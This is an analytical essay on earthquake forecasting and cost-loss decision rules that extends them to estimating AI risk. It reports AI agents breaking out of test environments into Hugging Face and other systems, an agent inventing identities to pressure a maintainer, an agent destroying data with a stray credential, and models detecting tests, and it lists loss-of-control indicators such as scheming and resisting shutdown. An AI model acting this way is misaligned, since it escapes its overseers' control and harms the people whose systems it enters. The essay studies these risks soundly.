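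To test reliability, a tester groups together the occasions on which a model gave roughly the same forecast and counts the earthquakes that followed. Skill requires a score that allows a comparison between models. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, recommend one that works well at low probabilities. A forecaster who expects x earthquakes when y then happen receives a penalty:

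penalty = x − y × ln x

Take three forecasters who each give the same forecast every week for 100 weeks, during which one earthquake happens.

| Expected earthquakes per week | Penalty in a quiet week | Penalty in the earthquake week | Total for 100 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 9.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 5.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 12.30 |

The forecaster who said 0.01 does best overall, although the first had a lower penalty in 99 of the weeks and the third had a lower one in the week of the earthquake. Judging by the earthquake week alone would therefore favor the third forecaster, who was the most alarmist.

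### How the forecasts have performed

Italy's system has run in real time since January 2013. Every midnight, and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, it forecasts earthquakes over the next seven days in each of 8,993 squares covering most of the country. It combines three models, giving more weight to those that have forecast better so far.

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts up to May 2020 with 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. The forecasts agreed well with the earthquakes overall, but were too low during the destructive sequence that began near Amatrice in central Italy in August 2016. After a strong earthquake, seismologists miss many small tremors in the noise, so the models have too little data just when people most want a forecast. The models also need time to adjust to a sequence that produces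 more aftershocks than usual.

Spassiani and colleagues also turned the forecasts into yes-or-no alarms. Alarms set wherever the weekly probability exceeded 0.01% covered about 5% of all squares and weeks and caught about 80% of the earthquakes. By the rule for warning signs, that is a gain of 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Catching 95% meant lowering the threshold to about 0.003% and covering 24% of squares and weeks, which reduced the gain to about 4. That threshold produced 1,702 correct alarms and about 7.4 million false ones. Both gains are measured against alarms scattered at random over Italy, which are easier to beat than the baseline used for L'Aquila. Part of the gain comes from knowing which regions have the most earthquakes, which a long-term hazard map already shows.

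Brehmer and colleagues checked the reliability of the same three models and of the official combination, using nearly 50 million forecasts for single squares from 2005 to 2020. One of the ETAS models was well calibrated, but the official combination tended to give probabilities that were too high in quiet places and too low where the danger was greatest. A public body that cares mainly about crises might do better with that ETAS model, although the two had almost the same overall score.

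The newest large test is *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated next-day forecasts made between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more. Of the 21 short-term models it focused on, 20 were consistent with the total number of earthquakes and 15 with their locations. Only two models passed a stricter test of the total, but that test wrongly assumes that earthquakes happen independently of one another.

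On the days when the strongest earthquakes in the study struck, all the forecasts were too low. This is mostly to be expected, since even a reliable forecast of 1% looks far too low on the day the earthquake happens. The forecasts for the first two days after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 are more worrying, because the models predicted too few aftershocks even though they had the main earthquake in their data by then.

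Short-term models have more trouble with swarms, in which many tremors occur and none stands out. The activity at L'Aquila looked like a swarm until 6 April. During a few months of 2012 that included a swarm near Brawley in southern California, no short-term model did significantly better than a fixed long-term map. Serafini and colleagues found swarms harder to forecast with their newer model too. The Brawley swarm may be a poor guide to swarms in the Apennines, however, because some researchers attribute it to a nearby geothermal plant pumping fluid.

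Machine learning has not yet replaced the older ETAS model. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) still treats ETAS as the main reference and cites comparisons in which purely neural models do not consistently beat it.

These tests mostly cover moderate earthquakes, because destructive ones are too rare. An earlier five-year test for Italy, in *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018), included 83 earthquakes of around magnitude 4 to 5 and only 14 larger ones. Testers have therefore checked the forecast rates of smaller earthquakes fairly well, but a forecaster who extrapolates from those rates to a 0.5% chance of a magnitude 6 is relying on the Gutenberg-Richter law to hold in that place and that week.

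### What the Commission recommended

In the summary of their recommendations, Jordan and colleagues called for four things that L'Aquila had lacked:

- Authorities should give the public open, authoritative and timely information on short-term probabilities, and keep it up to date.
- Experts in producing, delivering and using earthquake information should rigorously review a forecasting system before anyone bases advisories on it.
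- Forecasters should test every model in official use continuously on new earthquakes, against the long-term forecast and against rival short-term models.
- Officials should decide in advance which probabilities trigger which level of alert, after weighing costs and benefits.

Some costs and benefits are hard to value in money, such as whether people feel better prepared. Jordan's 2013 paper also stresses that scientists should estimate the danger and leave decisions about protective measures to civil protection authorities and individuals. California has long had a standing expert review body, the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council. In L'Aquila, by contrast, the head of civil protection called the experts together in the middle of a crisis, for a purpose he had already chosen. With a published forecast and agreed thresholds, he would have had much less to decide that week,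 and anyone could have seen that a reassuring interview contradicted the forecast.

Italy built the forecasting system and has tested it thoroughly, but as of 2023 the public could not see the forecasts. They went to the Major Risks Commission, the advisory body whose members had stood trial, in a report every four months and daily during important sequences. Spassiani and colleagues blame this largely on Italian law, which leaves unclear what scientists are responsible for when they deliver such information. Italy's disaster had prompted the recommendation to publish forecasts, but Italy had not followed it, partly because of the court case after the disaster.

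New Zealand and the United States do publish forecasts, but only for particular sequences. Leila Mizrahi's *Operational earthquake forecasting – What is it and how is it done?* describes a review of the three countries' systems. The review found no agreed standard model and no agreed test that a model must pass before officials use it, though the experts the reviewers consulted favoured ETAS as a default.

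### Whether such forecasts are useful

Some seismologists doubt that a well-tested probability of 0.5% helps anybody. Peresan, Kossobokov and Panza (2012) wrote *Operational earthquake forecast/prediction* to open a debate about the Commission's recommendations. They argue that a forecasting or prediction method should be judged against the full range of possible responses, from better preparedness to evacuation. That weakens the Commission's case against yes-or-no predictions. An alarm that lasts for months over a wide region would not justify evacuation, but it might justify inspecting hospitals or checking emergency supplies, even if most such alarms turn out to be false.

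Critics also say that agencies adopt probabilistic models without testing them properly. This was fair in 2011, when Jordan and colleagues admitted that few time-dependent models had been tested against enough observations to establish their reliability and skill. The Italian and Californian results since then have resolved much of this criticism, at least for moderate earthquakes.

In 2014 Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers made a more basic objection, that preparedness for earthquakes should not go up and down from week to week. Critics at the time called operational forecasting ineffective, distracting and dangerous. There is good evidence for the charge of distraction, some of it in the Commission's own report. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake caused immense destruction in Haiti, where builders had not prepared for strong shaking. The following month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake did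 far less damage for its size in Chile, which enforces strict building standards. Strong buildings protect people all year, including from the many earthquakes that come without foreshocks. If a government spent money on forecasts instead of strong buildings, more people would probably die.

Jordan and three colleagues replied the same year. According to *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), a summary from the Seismological Society of America, they pointed to experience in New Zealand, Italy and the United States. They rejected the fear that forecasts would cause panic, or would tire people until they stopped reacting, because they thought it underestimated the public's ability to recognise authoritative sources and make sensible decisions. Jordan said that people "deserve all the information that seismology can provide", and he and his colleagues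 concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option".

The reply makes a stronger case for giving people the information than for its usefulness to them. The Commission itself had conceded that nobody had convincingly shown what short-term forecasts add to civil protection beyond long-term hazard analysis. A good reliability score doesn't show this either, because people may act no differently even when a forecast is perfectly calibrated. But the critics' alternative, steady preparedness, leaves officials without an answer when a town has been shaking for three months, as L'Aquila had, and residents ask whether to sleep indoors.

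## Whether signs of AI danger can be given a probability

An official facing those residents could at least have asked a seismologist for a probability. But when several of the best-known people in the AI industry warned the public in September 2026, no one had a tested model for converting their worries into a probability of harm in the coming week.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly complained that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman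 of OpenAI acknowledged AI could go "very badly", and that Elon Musk of xAI referred to his 2014 post saying AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

None of these statements is a forecast in the seismologists' sense. Amodei named a period, six months to a year, but no probability, and he described what the agents might become able to do rather than what they will do. That period is also too long to count as imminent.

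Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Other informed people give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

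Hubinger's 10% is about 0.02% a week if spread evenly over the decade. This is only an illustration, and his opinion of current models suggests that he would not spread the risk evenly. If the risk doubled every year and still came to 10%, it would be about 0.0002% a week in the first year and 0.1% in the last. His estimate is a background probability rather than a warning about this week, though it may be a good reason to build AI more slowly.

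Another criticism of such warnings comes from The National Interest (2026), which argues that AI models "are not forces of nature" and that companies stress where the technology is heading more than their own choices to keep pushing ahead. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, people had lowered the safety limits for the test and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. An AI developer who estimates what its own system will do is partly forecasting its own decisions. If it finds the probability of harm too high, it can often lower it, whereas a seismologist can't do anything about the fault.

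### A catalogue with unknown gaps

The earthquake method needs a catalogue of past events, a background probability, a warning sign with a count of its hits and false alarms, and tests on events that happen after the forecast.

Existing AI incident databases are poor records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts who worried about selective reporting, including by developers who publicise their successes but not their failures. Entries often omit which tools were involved, and sources disagree widely about the damage. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to find out how often attacks succeed without AI, which is the baseline for measuring what AI adds.

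A seismometer records a tremor whether or not anybody is looking, but an AI incident can go unnoticed in a log for months. Nine days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. That summer's news reports showed a cluster of break-ins within a few weeks, much like a swarm of tremors, partly because people were searching old logs.

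Six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, can serve as a background probability only for tests set up like those. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. An ordinary customer's agent may be much safer, or much less safe because nobody is reviewing its logs.

The catalogue contains no cases of the worst outcomes, but their absence is only weak evidence about the risk. About 210 weeks have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe on the scale that worries Hubinger. If the chance had been 1.4% every week, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all 210 weeks without one. So, by the usual 95% standard, the record rules out only weekly chances above about 1.4%. Both 1% and one in a million remain possible. Even this limit assumes that the risk has stayed constant, although the models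 have changed completely.

### Capability tests, blocked accounts and near misses

Companies most often rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Jackson and colleagues consider these tests useful for showing that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and some tests have become too easy to distinguish between models.

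A passed test is also hard to use for short-term warnings, because once the best models pass it, their successors generally will too. The sign is then present every week, and its probability gain falls towards 1. A passed test may justify raising the background probability, and the first weeks after a release may deserve special attention, but it can't show that one later week is more dangerous than another.

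Misuse that a company detects in its customers' accounts is closer to an actual attack. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A sudden rise in such attempts could be a warning sign, or it could mean that the company had improved its detection. Blocking also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because if the company closes an account and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether it prevented an attack or stopped someone who would have failed anyway. The same person may also move to a model that runs on a private computer, where no company monitors its use.

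Near misses show that a chain of events can get most of the way to serious harm. The agent inside Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that in all the incidents it examined, including these two, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and the agents could reach the internet.

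Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur by counting small ones, because the ratio between the two is fairly stable. Nobody has found such a ratio for AI. There might be one disaster for every hundred escapes from a test environment, or one for every million, or the two might be so weakly related that counting escapes doesn't help predict disasters.

### A warning scale without probabilities

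The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to put signs like these in order. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. An *indicator* is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred. They list seven indicators:

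- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

A scale runs from Level 0, where there are no signs of danger anywhere, to Level 5, where control has broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale. Behaviour seen only in research counts as Level 1, and isolated incidents in real use count as Level 2.

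The scale gives people a common vocabulary and makes them write down in advance what would worry them, but it does not produce a forecast. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attach no probability to any level, and they don't report how often an indicator has preceded serious harm or led to nothing. Their only figure for the worst case, 5%, is a hypothetical chance that they think should be enough to make governments act. They document examples of all seven indicators by February 2026, so merely seeing one again is little help in predicting the coming week. The scale also has no rule for lowering the level after a quiet period, whereas the forecast probability of an earthquake falls within days as the tremors die away.

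In August the institute rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. Under its written criteria, two indicators in one system can count towards Level 3, and three in a single case towards Level 4. The institute identified three in the fake-identities case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 2 is still defensible, because the Level 4 criteria also mention widespread incidents and measurable harm, which were absent. But a careful reader could also have chosen Level 3, and no later event would show which rating was right.

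A rate would be more informative than a list of incidents. If developers published how many times per million runs their agents tried to get around a restriction, people could see whether the rate was rising or falling and compare it with the harm that followed.

### A fivefold rise in expert opinion

When researchers have no past cases to count, they can ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that it isn't feasible to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, so its method has experts estimate each step of an attack. The experts first answer individually and give a range as well as a best guess, which helps reduce overconfidence.

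Estimating an attack's chance of success means multiplying the chances of its steps, so small errors compound. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If experts put every step at 60%, they get almost 8%, about 2.5 times as high. Dependence between steps makes the calculation harder. Jackson and colleagues note that five estimates form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten estimates form 45, yet most current models assume no correlations.

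The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Participants directly estimated the chance of the final outcome, a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had acquired various capabilities, 13 in all.

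The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% for the year. This rose to 1.5%, a fivefold gain, if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems with laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. It is strange that the test result produced the higher estimate, because a good test score should hardly be more worrying than millions of people being able to make influenza. The difference is probably noise, but it is a reason not to take the 1.5% very literally.

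*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers ran the test themselves after seeing the experts' answers, and found that AI had already reached the threshold of matching the virologists. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. By the experts' figures, the risk was therefore already 1.5%.

A second panel disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 new people after August 2025, when AI had been matching the virologists for months. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Some of them may not have known about the test result, or may have thought that new safeguards made up for it. Even so, the increase disappeared when the researchers asked different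 people, so it is not a stable property of the warning sign.

The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. For L'Aquila, estimates from two seismological methods differed by a factor of about ten.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

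While these panels were estimating, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one step in the chain. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had the equipment but no protocols or teacher.

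Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), a difference close to statistical significance, and got further on average through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. Their 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

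So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists and no direct evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. It does show that a model can match expert virologists on a written test while a novice using models of the same generation still fails in the lab.

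The trial was also a rare chance to test the forecasters on something that had not happened yet. Before the results came out, the second panel's median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, but the groups were too small to show reliably which was more accurate. The first panel had expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, and the second expected AI to help novices far more than it did. The first error would make an estimate of the danger too low and the second would make it too high, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

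Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. After seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved much closer together, which may have been because they learned from the results or because they had seen and copied one another's forecasts. When Parry and colleagues asked about an imaginary future trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median outbreak risk only roughly doubled, to 0.7%. An attacker needs much more than laboratory skill, so the outbreak risk need not rise in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory.

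### Why this 5 is not like a seismologist's 5

A gain of 5 from an earthquake catalogue is a ratio of two counts. Anyone can repeat the counts, and the estimate will gradually improve as more earthquakes are recorded. The epidemic study's 5 is a ratio of two median expert opinions about a future year, one of them about a hypothetical world. This ratio of medians may also differ from the ratio a typical expert had in mind.

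Waiting will not soon show which figure is right. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower one, because the chance of this is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Agreement between studies adds little support for an estimate if they rely on the same kind of judgement. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, combines expert opinion with historical cases and the record of comparable events. It concludes that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, a nearly sevenfold increase. The historical cases give this estimate some independent support, but none of them involved an attacker with a modern AI model.

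These figures are also yearly, and even 1.5% a year is only about 0.03% a week. The capability behind the rise doesn't come and go like a swarm of tremors. The epidemic study is therefore mainly useful for setting a background probability and for deciding on lasting protections such as DNA screening. A warning about the next two weeks would need more specific evidence, such as signs that a particular group had acquired a pathogen and had a plan to use it.

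### Whether to publish weak numbers

One view is that numbers like these do more harm than good. In print, 1.5% looks the same whether it comes from millions of scored forecasts or from 46 people's opinions, and readers will remember the figure longer than the caveats. A company could also reassure the public by quoting whichever panel suited it, for example "experts put the risk at 0.2%". Jackson and colleagues, who favour quantifying risk, concede that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to calibrate against.

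They nevertheless argue that without numbers nobody can compare dangers or judge whether a safeguard is sufficient. Building the model helps even before it produces a figure, because people have to state their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing. A developer that sees a worrying sign and leaves its system running has already judged the risk acceptable, and declining to name a probability makes that judgement harder for others to check.

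Sceptics also make judgements about how likely AI danger is. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". He may well be right, but he could only know this if he had some idea of the likelihood.

The objection seems strongest against a single figure in a headline and much weaker against a range given with its source. A developer could tell a government agency: "Six of our engineers put the chance of a customer losing data through this fault in the next two weeks at between 0.1% and 2%. This is their judgement, and nobody has tested it." The agency could then question the engineers, ask outsiders for their own estimates, and keep a record to check how accurate such estimates are. It could do none of this if the developer said only that the risk was "low".

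### The harms closest to being measurable

Cybercrime has the best records. The FBI counted $10.3 billion in reported losses in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, so the FBI's next annual figures will provide at least a rough test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

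expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They find this workable for cyberattacks but consider the evidence on biological attacks too limited to support a number. Even for cyberattacks, the values they use are illustrative, and their starting estimate of worldwide damage, $500 billion a year, has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Yearly losses show whether the usual level of harm is rising, but not whether an attack is imminent. Newly published software flaws are more promising for estimating the chance of an attack soon. There are many every year, each affects a defined set of systems, and attackers usually either exploit one within weeks or lose much of their opportunity as people install the fix. Before the PHP fixes came out in October 2026, an analyst could have counted how many earlier flaws of similar severity in equally common software had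 led to mass break-ins within a month. The count would have given a rough estimate, possibly too low now that AI helps people build attacks faster.

Failures of widely used agents might be the easiest to measure, because the developer has the logs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent has completed 10 million runs and destroyed a customer's data in 50 of them. In 20 of those 50 runs, it had first used a stray credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. It used stray credentials in 4,000 runs altogether.

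probability gain = (20 ÷ 50) ÷ (4,000 ÷ 10,000,000) = 1,000

The chance of destroyed data is 0.0005% for an average run and 0.5% for a run with a stray credential. The earthquake method produces figures of this kind, and a developer could test them on the following month's runs.

It might not stay true for long, though. A fault in the Apennines behaves much the same from one decade to the next, while developers replace their models every few months. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same obstacle in the test environment as the models that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who had estimated the chance of an escape from how often those earlier models escaped would have put it close to zero.

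## How low a probability can justify action

Suppose a developer trusts its estimate that a coding agent has a 0.5% chance of destroying a customer's data in a run where it uses a stray credential. The developer still has to decide whether 0.5% is high enough to justify a precaution. That depends on how burdensome the precaution would be and how much loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

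Suppose the developer can pause such a run until a person has checked it. In this made-up example, a check costs $50 and always prevents the damage, while a destroyed database costs $100,000.

| | The agent would have destroyed data | The agent would have done no harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the run | $50 | $50 |
| Let it continue | $100,000 | $0 |

Call the cost of the measure C, the loss it would avert L, and the probability of the harm p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

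p > C ÷ L

The ratio C ÷ L is the *action threshold*, which here is 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05%. The probability for a run with a stray credential is 0.5%, ten times the threshold, and for an average run it is 0.0005%, a hundredth of it. The developer should therefore pause runs with a stray credential and leave other runs alone. About 995 of every 1,000 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary, but they are still worth making because 1,000 pauses cost $50,000 and prevent about $500,000 of damage.

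L is only the part of the loss that the measure averts. If the check caught half the faults, L would be $50,000 and the threshold would double. The probability gain does not appear in the rule.

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, gives 1% to 20% as typical thresholds for severe weather. Satellite operators use much lower thresholds for discussing what to do about a possible collision, since a discussion costs very little compared with a satellite. According to *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025), they commonly begin when the chance of a collision passes 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 100,000.

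Following the rule doesn't prevent all losses. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that even someone who knew the true probability would incur losses, because they wouldn't know the outcome.

### Putting a price on lives

An evacuation mostly averts loss of life, so the rule needs a monetary value for a life. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) bases this value on what Italian authorities were already paying families to move away from Vesuvius. Families living close to the volcano could get €30,000, or about €8,600 per person. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were in effect paying €860,000 for each life saved. Marzocchi and Woo round this down to €800,000.

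Marzocchi and Woo put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 per person, or 1% of the value of a life. They estimate that evacuating before an eruption would save about one resident in ten, because the eruption would kill only some of the people who stayed and some residents would not leave when told to. The threshold probability of an eruption that justifies evacuation is therefore 1% ÷ 0.1 = 10%.

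A similar study for Auckland, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, gives evacuation thresholds ranging from a 0.3% to a 2% probability of volcanic impact. The lowest is for a one-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, and the highest is for three months and NZ$1.8 million. Officials with the same estimate of the volcanic risk could therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of about seven.

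### Whether evacuating L'Aquila would have paid

Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, applied the rule to L'Aquila. They had outlined their method in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (2009). The method starts from an earthquake forecast, uses it and the soil at each site to estimate shaking, and then estimates deaths from the shaking and the types of building there. It then compares the deaths a measure would avert with the measure's cost.

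They found that the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake, but not by enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. They concluded that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective" and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues carried out a similar analysis of the weakest buildings, such as houses with dry-stone or mud walls, in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (2016). They valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuation is worth its cost if it reduces a person's chance of dying that day by more than $50 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

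To turn this into an earthquake probability, suppose for illustration that a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would kill one in 20 people in the weakest houses. The threshold for evacuating those houses is then 0.1% a day. If the earthquake would kill one in 200 people across the whole city, the threshold for evacuating everybody is ten times higher, at 1% a day.

Two ETAS models gave a chance of 0.005% and 0.01% for the day of the earthquake, at least ten times too low to justify evacuating even the weakest houses. Gulia and colleagues also tried a model that allowed for a change in the proportion of small to large tremors. In the last week, the b in the Gutenberg-Richter law had dropped from about 1.0 to 0.66, so earthquakes became 4.6 times rarer with each unit of magnitude instead of ten times. Over the five units from magnitude 1.3, the smallest tremors they used, to 6.3, this makes a large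 earthquake about 50 times as likely. This model's forecast reached 0.45% a day. From three days before the earthquake, evacuating the weakest buildings would have been justified at a cost of $50 per person.

This doesn't show that officials should have evacuated those buildings. Gulia and colleagues knew how the sequence had ended, and a small error in b becomes a large one over five steps. They say the model needs testing on many past sequences, including ones that led to no large earthquake, and then on future ones.

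The cost of an evacuation also grows the longer the danger lasts. In *When is the probability of a large Earthquake too small?*, Marzocchi, Iervolino and colleagues (2015) studied an earthquake sequence at Pollino in southern Italy that lasted more than a year without a destructive earthquake. At $50 a day, keeping people out of their homes for a year would cost over $18,000 per person.

A stronger warning sign can justify evacuation. In *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016) simulated a repeat of the 1356 Basel earthquake. They found that a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more would justify evacuating central Basel, though not necessarily the rest of the city.

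### Cheaper precautions

Evacuation is one of the most expensive measures a city can take. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) collected rough costs for some smaller measures in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. The thresholds below follow from those costs.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking 100 boxes off high shelves | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |
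| Sending more soldiers and firefighters to the area | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Taking down a shop sign | $20 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Emptying the stocks of a petrochemical plant | €20,000 | €20,000,000 | 0.1% |

The figure for the shop sign assumes a 1% chance that a falling sign kills somebody, with a life again valued at $1 million. These thresholds apply to the chance of damaging shaking, which smaller earthquakes can also cause.

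Douglas and Azarbakht mapped where in Europe such measures would be worthwhile. They found that measures costing less than 1% of the averted loss can be worthwhile during periods of raised danger in the more seismically active parts of the Mediterranean. In northern Europe, measures would rarely be worthwhile unless the danger had risen enormously or they cost almost nothing.

Some measures are worth taking even at the background probability, and Douglas and Azarbakht note that people should take these all the time. A short-term warning is useful only for measures that are worth taking at the current probability but not at the background one.

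Many precautions are also less of a burden when people choose them for themselves. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, points out that a city may have little space for evacuees while many residents have friends or relatives in stronger buildings. People also differ in how much they would pay to avoid a danger. He therefore recommends that governments inform and nudge people, and issue orders only when the danger is much more certain.

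### An invented flaw in widely used software

All the figures in this example are invented. In a normal week, attackers have a 0.01% chance of exploiting a certain program on a massive scale. Then researchers find a flaw, and the chance for the coming week rises to 0.5%. A mass attack would do $50 billion of damage, and prompt action would avert $10 billion of that. The developer could send all users an urgent notice to install a patch, which would cost $20 million, mostly in its customers' working time. Or it could shut the service down for the week, which would cost $2 billion.

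| Measure | Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 0.5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patch notice | $20 million | 0.2% | Yes |
| Shutdown | $2 billion | 20% | No |

Both measures reduce the expected loss by 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which is enough to justify spending $20 million but far too little to justify spending $2 billion.

Even if a shutdown prevented all $50 billion of the damage instead of a fifth of it, its threshold would be 4%, eight times the actual probability. If the notice has already gone out, the shutdown can avert only the remaining $40 billion, which raises the threshold to 5%.

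In an ordinary week, when the probability is 0.01%, the same protection is worth $1 million. The developer should therefore already be taking any measure that would avert the $10 billion in harm for less than $1 million. The new evidence matters for measures costing between $1 million and $50 million.

These thresholds include everyone's costs and losses, but the developer might count only its own. Suppose that sending the notice would cost it $10 million in lost sales, and that only $1 billion of the damage would fall on the developer. The notice would save it a fifth of that, $200 million, so its private threshold is 5%, or 25 times the public one. At 0.5%, a developer that estimated the probability honestly but considered only its own interests would keep quiet.

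The choice of costs can change an official threshold in the same way. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) finds that placing a high value on the direct costs of a collapse leads to earlier warnings and more false alarms, while placing a high value on traffic delays leads to fewer closures. Anyone who publishes a threshold should therefore also publish the costs used to set it and say who bears them.

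### If the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten

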